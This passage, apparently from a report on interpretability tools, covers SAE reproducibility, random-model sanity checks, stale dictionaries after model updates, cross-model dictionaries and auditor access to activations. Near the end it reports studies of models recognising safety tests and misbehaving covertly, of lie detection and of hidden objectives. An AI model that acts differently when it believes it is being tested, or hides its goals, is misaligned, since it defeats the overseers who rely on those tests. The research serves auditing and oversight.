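Even if two SAEs learned identical directions, they could use different latents to represent the same text. Suppose the toy dictionary from earlier had an extra latent for "valve replacement" with the direction (0.7, 0.7). One SAE could rebuild the activation (2.1, 2.1) as 3 × (0.7, 0.7), using only the new latent. Another could rebuild it as 2.1 × (1, 0) + 2.1 × (0, 1), using "heart disease" and "replacing a part". Both reconstructions are exact, but someone searching for text that activates "heart disease"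 would find this text only with the second SAE.

Statisticians call a problem identifiable if only one answer fits the data. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a stable dictionary isn't enough to make the active latents identifiable. They then tried three changes to the standard TopK design, adding them one at a time. The first lets latents have negative strengths, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. The second penalizes overlap between latents that are active together, and the third gives the encoder several steps instead of one to choose the latents.

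The table shows how similar two runs' directions were and how much their active latents overlapped. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Design | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia 160M: directions | Pythia 160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
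| Overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step encoder added | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Each SAE for Pythia had 40 active latents per token, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two standard SAEs agreed on roughly 23 of the 40. Allowing negative strengths raised this to about 31, with slightly worse reconstruction. The full set of changes solved the problem almost perfectly on artificial data. On the real model, it reconstructed activations best but gave the least consistent results, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training an SAE with all the changes. No dictionary currently available is certain to give reproducible readings.

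### Random directions and untrained models

A latent that recurs in every run could still be an artefact of the method. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with part of the system replaced by random numbers. If the new result looks just as good, the original result isn't evidence that the tool has learned something about the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the training of SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B in three ways. In one version, they gave the decoder random directions and kept them fixed. In another, they froze the encoder instead. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder's directions change during training but kept their similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

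The baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on the standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted a latent's activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a known concept with a single latent. They scored slightly higher than the trained SAEs, 0.73 against 0.72, on editing one fact without changing others. With so many latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

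These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they may seem. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a lot. For one design, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance, the trained version 85%, and the fully frozen version only 58%. Fully frozen decoders also did clearly worse at editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

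Their experiment on artificial data supports that criticism. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Other researchers have randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for untrained Pythia models often got description and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for the trained models. High scores for an untrained model can't reflect learned concepts, because it hasn't learned any. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2. Descriptions for the untrained model could still score highly, but the share of latents that were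 stable across seeds fell sharply. Training SAEs with several seeds can therefore reveal a problem that description scores don't.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for the false positives they produce. Researchers can easily make the same mistake when they search a dictionary. If someone tests a million latents for a link with patients' race, and accepts any result with a 5% or lower probability of arising by chance, about 50,000 latents will pass even if none is related to race.

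*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a model as a statistical estimate and test it against a randomised model. In its main example, the researchers trained probes to tell from the activations of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model did significantly better than the random copies.

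The test works out how often a random model does at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (number of random models + 1)

If 3 of 100 random models match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random models are enough for p to fall just below the usual limit of 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

Random models do well here because different words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", still produce different activations, which a probe can learn to separate. The probe's success doesn't show that BERT learned to represent sentiment, since the information was already in the words. This may not matter for a monitor, because a probe that reliably catches requests for malware is useful even if a probe on a random model would catch them too. But it matters a great deal if an auditor uses the probe as evidence of what the model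 has learned or how it reaches its answers.

Comparing against a randomised model can't rule out every error. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well, and collecting more of the same data won't show which is right. Experiments that change the model can mislead too. If two parts of a model can each produce the same answer, switching off just one won't change the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends asking the model more varied questions and reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of picking one.

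This is why the hospital should also change only the patient's race in its notes and compare the assistant's answers. That test doesn't depend on a dictionary, a description or a seed. A second dictionary trained on the same activations is a weaker check, because it may miss the same things as the first. If the answers don't change, the latent may still respond to race, but the investigators have no evidence that it affects those answers.

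### Shared errors and private tools

When many people use one dictionary, somebody is more likely to notice its mistakes, as Ahsan and Wallace did with Google's descriptions. But until someone notices, every user gets the same error, as happened with widely used brain-imaging software. If a description has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten studies that rely on it have a 10% chance of all being wrong, and readers could easily mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations.

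The publisher can reduce this risk by releasing dictionaries trained with several seeds, as Google did for one setting of Gemma Scope 2, and by saying which latents recur across them. A user could then cite a numbered latent and show that it has close matches in other runs.

Private tools are less likely to share errors, and their owners may test them very thoroughly, as Google did with its cyber-misuse probes. Simple probes are also easier to reproduce than SAEs. With the usual training method, a basic linear probe has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so retraining it gives nearly the same probe. The more complex probes do depend on the seed. But outsiders don't have Gemini's activations or Google's test prompts, so they can't repeat the tests or look for cases that Google missed. Song and colleagues suggest that consistency scores would make findings from private data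 more credible. That's probably true, though readers would still have to trust the company that calculated the scores.

A company could also apply its method to an open model and publish the examples, the code and the results. Outsiders could then find flaws in the method, even though they couldn't confirm how well the private version works.

### What a report should disclose

Many of these checks are cheap. Shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations needs no retraining of the language model, and researchers can reuse activations that they have already saved. Whether a report relies on a public dictionary or a private tool, it should state:

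- whether the tool merely detects something or the model is supposed to use it in reaching its answers, and for what kinds of text the claim holds;
- the exact model version, layer and site, with the dictionary's release and the latent's number if they are public, or the training data and settings if the tool is private;
- how many latents, layers and designs the investigators tried before choosing this result, and whether they confirmed it on new examples;
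- how many seeds they trained, how often the latent or result recurred, and what they counted as a match;
- how the same analysis performed with shuffled labels, a randomised model or a partly frozen SAE;
- how much the result varies between samples of text;
- what other methods they tried, including any that disagreed;
- which weights, activations and examples outsiders can't see, and whether anyone outside the organisation has run the tool.

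## Keeping tools valid when the model changes

A finding needs an exact model version attached because developers keep changing their models. They compress a model to make it cheaper to run, tune it for conversation, train it on newer text or replace it. Each change alters the activations that interpretability tools read. A stale dictionary, meaning one trained on an earlier version of a model and applied unchanged to a later one, may work almost as well as before or not at all, depending mostly on how much the model has changed.

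### Compression

Compression is usually the mildest change. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest pruning method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. A newer method, Wanda, also uses the typical size of each weight's input. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is typically 50, while another weight is 1 and its input is typically 0.01. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, which changes the layer's output by 5. Wanda would remove the second, which changes the output by only 0.01.

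*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) proves an upper limit on an unchanged dictionary's error in reconstructing the pruned model's activations. The limit rises with the average of ‖ΔW x‖², where x is the layer's input and ΔW is the change in its weights. In the example, this average is 25 for magnitude pruning and 0.0001 for Wanda.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tests Google's public dictionaries on pruned versions of two small Gemma models. The table shows the results with half the weights removed. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 64 is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 64 equally likely tokens.

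| Model | Pruning | FVU of the old dictionary | Active latents per token | Model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

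Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries. The Gemma 3 figures support this only weakly, because pruning left the model with a perplexity of 34,020. It could barely predict text, and nobody would deploy it. A milder test, in which magnitude pruning removed 20% of the weights, is more informative. Perplexity rose from 64 to 94, while the FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.015.

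The very low FVUs may also be largely due to a few extremely large activations, which can make almost any dictionary look good. When the researchers trained their own SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, they first rescaled the activations so that no single number could dominate. These SAEs had an FVU of 0.367, even with 64 active latents instead of 11.

They also trained new SAEs on each model before and after pruning and looked for matching latents. Rare latents were more likely to have a match than common ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 30% of the weights removed by Wanda, 96% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 57% of the most common fifth. This would be good news for safety, since the latents that matter most for safety may well be rare, but it could be an accident of training. The SAEs compared before and after pruning apparently had the same seed, and training used only 1.5 million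 tokens. Rare latents get few updates in such a short run, so they may match only because neither copy had moved far from the same random starting point. SAEs trained on the same unpruned model with different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents. Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern across seeds, with common latents much more consistent than rare ones.

There is better evidence that a dictionary can survive careful pruning. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights in the attention blocks and MLPs of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, then trained new SAEs on the pruned models. The original SAEs did about as well as the new ones on most tests, so retraining gained little.

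An average score can hide failures in individual latents. Gupte and colleagues note in their 2026 pruning paper that a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving wrongly, as long as the others make up for them. They also found that pruning did the most harm in the middle layers, whichever method they used. A company that relies on particular latents should therefore test those latents after compressing the model, as well as checking the overall FVU.

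### Chat tuning

An early experiment on Mistral 7B tested whether a dictionary trained on the base model would work on the version tuned for chat. On ordinary text, the base model's dictionary explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The two were almost equal on loss recovered (98.9% and 99.0%).

Those figures leave out the largest activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. With them included, the old dictionary explained only 32%. Training it for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations raised this to 65%. The dictionary trained on the chat model from the start also reached 69% on this test, but needed 800 million tokens. The extra training therefore recovered most of the loss with less than 1% as much data.

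In the same experiment, however, dictionaries for the first Gemma 2B didn't work on its chat version, apparently because tuning had changed that model's weights more than usual. A change that a developer calls tuning may therefore not be small.

Google used the same kind of repair for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two open conversation datasets and had the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models reply to them. They then continued training the base dictionaries on the activations from these conversations. Training converged faster than it would have from a random start. Each latent in a chat dictionary also has a counterpart in the base dictionary, so researchers can compare the two models directly.

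This probably saves some work on descriptions too, because a latent that has barely moved likely means much the same as before. The method starts with concepts from the base model, though, and auditors are often more interested in what tuning added, such as the habit of refusing harmful requests. Crosscoders are better suited to finding these additions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders that learn one dictionary for both versions of a model, with a separate direction for each latent in each version. Researchers can then see which concepts shifted during tuning and which emerged. But every new pair of versions needs a new crosscoder.

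### Continued training

A model that keeps learning from new text can move further from its original dictionary with each update. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) follows this process through five generations of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In each generation, the model wrote about 5.1 million tokens and then trained on them. The researchers chose this kind of training because machine-written text is becoming more common on the web, so future models will probably learn partly from the output of earlier ones.

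Any further training changes the activations, whatever the text. To isolate the effect of machine-written text, Gupte and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same amount of real text, with the same settings, and compared the two copies at every generation. For a score where higher is better, the measure is

damage = score on the real-text copy − score on the self-trained copy

The original dictionaries fitted the self-trained models worse with each generation. In Pythia this happened with all three SAE designs and all three dictionary sizes, and the fit worsened most for the largest dictionary. In Gemma the dictionary for an early layer hardly deteriorated, the one for a middle layer got moderately worse, and the one for a late layer got much worse. The late-layer result is inconvenient because researchers often find the more abstract concepts in later layers.

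Training each dictionary further on the new activations closed most of the gap in reconstruction, even for Gemma's late layer. The researchers conclude that a dictionary that performs worse after an update may need to be adapted rather than replaced.

The experiment was harsher than most real updates in one way, since the models trained only on their own output and got worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity was 2.13 times that of its copy trained on real text, and Gemma's was 1.46 times. But the damage score understates the problem because it subtracts the staleness the two copies share. It therefore can't show how stale a dictionary becomes after ordinary training on real text, which is what most buyers would want to know. Each model went through the five generations only once, so some of the pattern could be chance.

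### The cost of a stale dictionary

To work out what an old dictionary costs, Gupte and colleagues used a simplified autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of directions and has no thresholds. The directions it keeps define a subspace, such as a line or a flat plane within the space of possible activations. The autoencoder reconstructs everything inside the subspace perfectly and loses everything outside it. The cost of using an old subspace on a new model is then

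cost of staleness = error with the old subspace − error with the best current subspace

Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances of the current activations, and let P be the projection onto a subspace, the operation that keeps only the part of an activation inside it. The average error is the total variation minus the variation that the projection keeps:

error(P) = tr(Σ) − tr(PΣ)

Here tr means the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The total, tr(Σ), is the same for both subspaces, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other:

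cost of staleness = tr(P_new Σ) − tr(P_old Σ) = tr[(P_new − P_old) Σ]

The cost can never be negative, because P_new is by definition the best projection for the current activations.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the dictionary can keep only one direction. It keeps the first axis and has an error of 1, or an FVU of 10%. An update then rotates the distribution by 30 degrees. The old direction now captures 9 × cos²(30°) + 1 × sin²(30°) = 7 of the total variance of 10, so the error is 3. A dictionary rotated by the same angle would still have an error of 1, so staleness adds 2 to the error and raises the FVU to 30%.

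In this example, the loss at any angle is (9 − 1) × sin²(angle). A turn of 10 degrees loses only 0.24, while a turn of 30 degrees loses 2, about eight times as much. This may partly explain why dictionaries work well after small updates and badly after large ones. A change in size alone causes no loss. If both variances doubled without any turn, the old direction would still be the best one. A real SAE could still behave differently after such a change, because larger activations would push more latents over their thresholds.

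The same subtraction explains why adapting the dictionary closed the gap between the two copies of each model. Suppose the old dictionary has an error of 3 on the self-trained copy and 1.5 on the real-text copy, while an adapted dictionary has an error of 1 on each. Staleness then adds 2 to the error on the first copy and 0.5 to the error on the second, and this difference of 1.5 is the entire gap between the copies.

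### Why a repaired dictionary can still mislead

An adapted dictionary can have low reconstruction error even if its individual latents no longer mean what they used to. Low error shows that the dictionary covers the right subspace, but different sets of directions can cover the same subspace, much as they do in SAEs trained with different seeds.

Take a simplified dictionary with two latents. The first is 1 for texts about hearts and −1 for texts about cars. The second is 1 if the text mentions replacing a part and −1 if it doesn't. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. If the old strengths were z₁ and z₂, the new ones are (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2:

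| Text | Old latents | New latents |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, part replaced | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Heart, nothing replaced | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Car, part replaced | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Car, nothing replaced | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

The reconstruction is still perfect for all four texts, but the first new latent is 0 for one heart text and one car text, so the old label "heart" no longer fits it. Subtracting the second new latent from the first gives 1.41 for both heart texts and −1.41 for both car texts, so a probe that uses both latents works as well as before. But a person who trusts the description of a single latent would be misled.

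Gupte and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia. They used 35 classification tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography, and trained probes on the best one, two or five latents or on the whole dictionary. Probes on a few latents got worse over the generations, and adapting the dictionary didn't restore them. Probes on the whole dictionary stayed close to the real-text copy. In Gemma, adapting the dictionary mostly repaired even the probes on a few latents, so the turn can happen but isn't certain. Real SAEs also allow only a few active latents at a time, which makes some sets of directions better than others and may help keep the latents in place.

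A hospital that watches one latent for signs that race is affecting its assistant needs to check more than FVU after an update. It should also keep one set of notes that ought to activate the latent and another that ought not to, and run both through every new version.

### One dictionary for several models

An old dictionary doesn't work on a new model trained from scratch. If the new model's activations have a different length, the old encoder can't process them. Even if the lengths match, the numbers mean different things. Users of open models can put off the problem by staying on the same version, since the published weights never change, but they miss the improvements in newer models.

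A cross-model dictionary would avoid starting again. In September 2026, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, described one that serves four small models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. It has 32,768 latents, and training works as follows:

1. All four models read the same text. They split it into different tokens, so the software finds the points where the token boundaries line up and takes each model's activation there.
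2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into a score for every shared latent.
3. The software rescales each model's scores to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Without the rescaling, Gemma's much larger activations would decide almost everything. In one test they supplied 93% of the total.
4. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the chosen latents. Training also requires the decoder to rebuild it from the latent strengths of each of the other models, so a given latent has to stand for much the same thing in all four.
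5. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone. A user can then apply the finished dictionary to one model without running the other three.

Latent 500, for example, has a different direction in each model. The models share the numbered list of latents and their descriptions. Because the directions differ, SharedSAE has 478 million parameters, the same as four separate SAEs of that size, but people can write one description per latent instead of four.

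SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average when latents were selected separately for each model. Dedicated SAEs, each trained for one model, explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary kept 96.6% of their performance. For a typical token, 59 of the 128 selected latents were the same for all four models.

After this training, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and the original four encoders and decoders. To attach a new model, they train only an encoder and a decoder for it, using the latents that the original models select on the same text. In half of the training steps, the new model selects the latents by itself. With these steps, the dictionary explained 78% of the variance in Qwen3.5 2B's activations when that model used it alone, compared with 35% without them.

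The researchers tested this by leaving out each of the four original models in turn, training on the other three, and then attaching the fourth. Each attachment took under 50 minutes on one GPU. On average, the attached models reached 97.9% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE. These dedicated SAEs seem to have trained for less time than those behind the 96.6% figure. Compared with the longer-trained ones, the average is about 95%. The chat-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another developer, did slightly better than their dedicated SAEs.

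Only about 11% of the shared descriptions met the researchers' standard for clarity when tested on a given model, although dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4–10%. Descriptions that were clear in one model usually suited the others as well. But a latent that responds to the same texts in two models may affect their answers differently. Scores for each latent's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. An auditor could use an existing description as a first guess about a new model but would still have to test what the latent does there.

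A frozen dictionary probably also has trouble with concepts that only the new model has, because it has no latents set aside for them. If a later model learned to recognise safety tests and the original four had not, the dictionary might have no latent for this. Reconstruction could still look good, because one missing concept adds very little to the average error. An old dictionary may therefore be unreliable for finding anything unexpected in a new model.

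### Adapters between models

A month earlier, Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, had proposed translating between models without a central dictionary. Their system converts every model's activations into a common form, a list of 3,072 numbers. Each model has a pair of adapters, which are simple linear formulas, one to convert its activations into the common form and one to convert them back. Small shared networks sit between the adapters and the common form. After training the adapters and shared networks with four models, the researchers froze them and attached a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, by fitting only its own pair of adapters.

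Any tool built for the common form should then work on every attached model. Kim and colleagues tried three kinds:

- Probes for nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy. They trained these on the four original models, where the average AUC was 0.966, slightly above the 0.963 of probes trained separately for each model. On OLMo, without any retraining, the average was 0.959. The probe for bias did noticeably worse there, at 0.853.
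- An SAE with 32 active latents per token. Any two models, including OLMo, agreed on about 24 of the 32 for the same text.
- A natural language autoencoder built for Qwen2.5 7B. From its descriptions, a classifier could tell which of the nine kinds of text the model had been reading 95% of the time for Qwen2.5 itself, 88–94% for the four original models and 85% for OLMo.

The adapter method covers more kinds of tool than SharedSAE does and needs little data to attach a model. Performance on OLMo stopped improving after about 10,000 text positions. These positions don't need labels, so a company could take over a working probe without owning the examples it was trained on.

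But the method suits only compatible models. Before training, the researchers tested whether a simple formula could match each candidate's activations to those of a Llama model, and they dropped the candidates that failed. At least 90% of matches were correct for the models they kept, compared with at most 5% for the others. A funder can't assume that the next important model will be compatible.

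The translation can also lose detail. OLMo's activations have 4,096 numbers, more than the common form can hold, and only 73% of their variance remained after conversion to that form and back. The other models, attached in the same way, kept 97–98%. The properties in the probe tests survived this loss, but rarer ones might not.

Neither method has results for flagship-scale models. SharedSAE's largest model has about 2 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues connected ten further models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, to their common form, but for these they mainly checked that the same text ended up in the same place in that form. They tried their probes and SAE on models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Both teams read only one layer of each model, and neither followed a product through several versions.

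A more modest approach is to use one model's dictionary as a starting point for another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a simple linear formula to transfer an SAE's weights from a small model to a larger one. Training the larger model's SAE this way can take about half as much compute as training it from scratch. The new dictionary still needs its own checks, but the one a funder paid for could keep some of its value after people stop using the model it was built for.

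### Retraining probes

Probes can also become less accurate when a model changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports tests of probes trained on one version of a model and applied unchanged to the next. Quantization alone did little harm, but tuning Qwen2.5 7B on just 256 examples of when to refuse a request lowered the probes' score by 8.1 percentage points. This is a very small update by a developer's standards, and nobody would notice the drop without retesting the probes.

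The researchers also tried describing each activation by its similarity to a set of reference texts, hoping these similarities would change less than the activations themselves. One version helped on a 3-billion-parameter model but made staleness worse on a 7-billion-parameter one, so it isn't a dependable substitute for retraining.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that retraining probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. The updated model still represented the properties the probes were meant to detect, but in different directions. The damage varied by property. Tuning for privacy did the most harm to probes for private information, while tuning for safety left a probe for refusals fairly stable. A company should therefore retest all its monitors after an update, starting with those closest to what the update was meant to change.

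This takes little work if the company has kept its labelled examples. Running a few thousand examples through a new model, as many as Google used for its cyber-misuse probes, takes very little computing. The company also has to keep a separate test set and choose new thresholds, because a score may not mean the same thing on the new model. If it deleted the examples, for instance to protect users' privacy, it would have to redo most of the work.

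A dictionary has no comparable set of answers to check it against. Adapting an old dictionary takes fewer resources than training a replacement, but somebody still has to retest its descriptions.

### When a method goes out of use

A tool can also lose its value because researchers stop developing the method behind it. Google DeepMind, for example, cut back its work on SAEs after disappointing tests, less than a year after publishing its first large suite of dictionaries. When the team released its second suite, McDougall and colleagues said they had become less excited over the past year about research into new SAE designs, but were still interested in tracing calculations through a model and in using dictionaries to debug strange behaviour.

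The change didn't make the existing dictionaries worse. Gemma 3's weights are fixed, so its dictionaries will fit it as well in ten years as they do now. But if fewer people work on SAEs, a new flagship model is less likely to get a dictionary, and there may be fewer people to correct descriptions or maintain the software. Natural language autoencoders already compete with dictionaries as a tool for discovery, and something else may replace them in turn.

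A funder can limit this risk by paying for things that don't depend on one method. Saved activations can be used to train many kinds of tool, but only for the model that produced them. Labelled examples and audit problems with known answers remain useful when the model or the method changes. The 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test SAEs would work just as well for testing later methods.

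## Giving outside auditors access

Even an up-to-date dictionary is useless to an auditor who can't obtain the model's activations. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open model and compute its activations. A closed flagship model's activations stay on its developer's servers, and the developer decides who may see them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes ways for outsiders to assess AI companies, describes third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

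### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send text and read the replies, while white-box access also allows reading or altering the model's activations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places grey-box access between the two, for auditors who see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token. This grey category also includes some reading of activations, so an auditor promised "grey-box access" may not get the activations that a dictionary needs. An agreement is safer if it lists exactly what the auditor may do.

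For interpretability tools, five levels matter most:

| Access | What a dictionary for the model lets an auditor do | What an auditor can learn about a deployment's own monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing, because there are no activations to read | Which prompts the service blocks, but not which safeguard blocked them |
| Descriptions of latents | See which concepts the developer reports finding, and plan tests around them | The equivalent is documents on its policy and error rates, which the auditor has to take on trust |
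| Remote queries to activations | Check whether a latent responds to the texts its description predicts | How many attacks it misses, and how many false alarms it raises, on the auditor's own examples |
| Work on the developer's premises | Run it on real users' text, and use private dictionaries | Whether the live threshold is sensible and what happens after an alarm |
| Full weights | Retrain it with new seeds, or compare it with one for a randomised model | Whether the results hold up in repeated tests, if the developer also hands over the monitor |

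Auditors can run some important checks with text alone, such as changing the patient's race in a hospital note and comparing the answers. Descriptions of a model's latents are of limited additional help. Anthropic published examples of latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders couldn't use them to check whether a latent was active in their own conversations.

Remote queries would be a big improvement, but the auditor would also need a dictionary for that exact model, and no closed flagship has a public one. Training one remotely is hardly practical, given the 172 terabytes or so of activations that a typical SAE for Gemma 3 27B would need. A probe needs far less. Google's cyber-misuse probes used 3,175 training examples, and one average activation for each would take up

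3,175 × 21,504 bytes ≈ 68 megabytes

Unless the developer supplies a dictionary, then, remote access mainly helps auditors who use probes.

A developer could also run a private dictionary itself and return only the active latents. If 100 latents were active on a token, and each latent's number and strength together took eight bytes, the reply would be 800 bytes instead of 21,504. This would also hide details such as the length of the activation. But an auditor who had the decoder could rebuild most of the activation from those 800 bytes, so a developer that wanted to keep activations secret would have to keep the decoder secret too.

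### What activations add to an audit

How much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network as the auditor's probe and varied its size, the number of layers it had access to and the number of queries it could make.

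One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small classifiers whose true gaps they knew. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04–0.10, while seeing the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01–0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor measuring it should probably ask for more queries before asking for activations.

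Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. Given only the final prediction, the probe did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50. Adding both the raw score behind the prediction and the hidden layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average, and the layer closest to the input contributed noticeably. This matters for any remote service, because an auditor without the weights has to trust that the developer ran the right text through the right model. A developer could also fake the activations, though Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

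The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers had an AUC of 0.90. A probe trained on only 100 transcripts, but with access to one hidden layer, reached 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the AUC was 0.98. Nearly all of the gain came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was an exception, since its probes kept improving with access to more layers.

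These probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. Even with the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral were close to chance on one kind, in which a model picks a wrong answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. More training data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. An auditor with excellent access but a narrow set of examples could therefore wrongly clear a model.

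The strongest case for white-box access is that some models recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, collected several examples in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers deleted the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another condition, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary users don't have the permission to edit the model's reasoning that this experiment required. Anthropic's probes and text-generating tools found signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases for its Mythos Preview model, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%, so an outsider who could read only the text would have missed most of these cases.

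Apollo Research would benefit from wider access, and results from auditing games give its argument only mixed support. Goyal and colleagues cite one game in which a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team limited to text did not. But the first team may have succeeded largely because of the training data, and the AI investigators in *AuditBench* did best with black-box tools. White-box access probably matters most when the auditor has a specific reason to distrust what the model writes.

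### Running an experiment on a hosted model

An auditor doesn't need a copy of a model to read its activations. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a system that sends the experiment to the model. NNsight is a free Python package that prepares the experiment, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US computing service that runs it. An experiment goes through these steps:

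1. The researcher writes ordinary code on their own computer, naming a model and the points at which to read or change its activations. In one example, the code switches on three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which reverses the meaning of the model's output from "truth" to "lie".
2. NNsight doesn't run the code straight away. It records the code as an intervention graph, a list of calculations with links to the model. Some links take values out of the model, and others put new values in. The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can't use a late activation to change an earlier one that it depends on.
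3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF, which has already loaded the model, inserts the researcher's calculations at the chosen points and runs everything together. It splits a very large model across many GPUs, each of which receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

A researcher with a public dictionary can include its encoder in the graph and download only the active latents. Several people can also use one loaded copy of a model at the same time. On an ordinary supercomputer, each of them would have to load their own, and a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load.

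This practical barrier seems to have held research back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, even though much better open models were available for part of that time.

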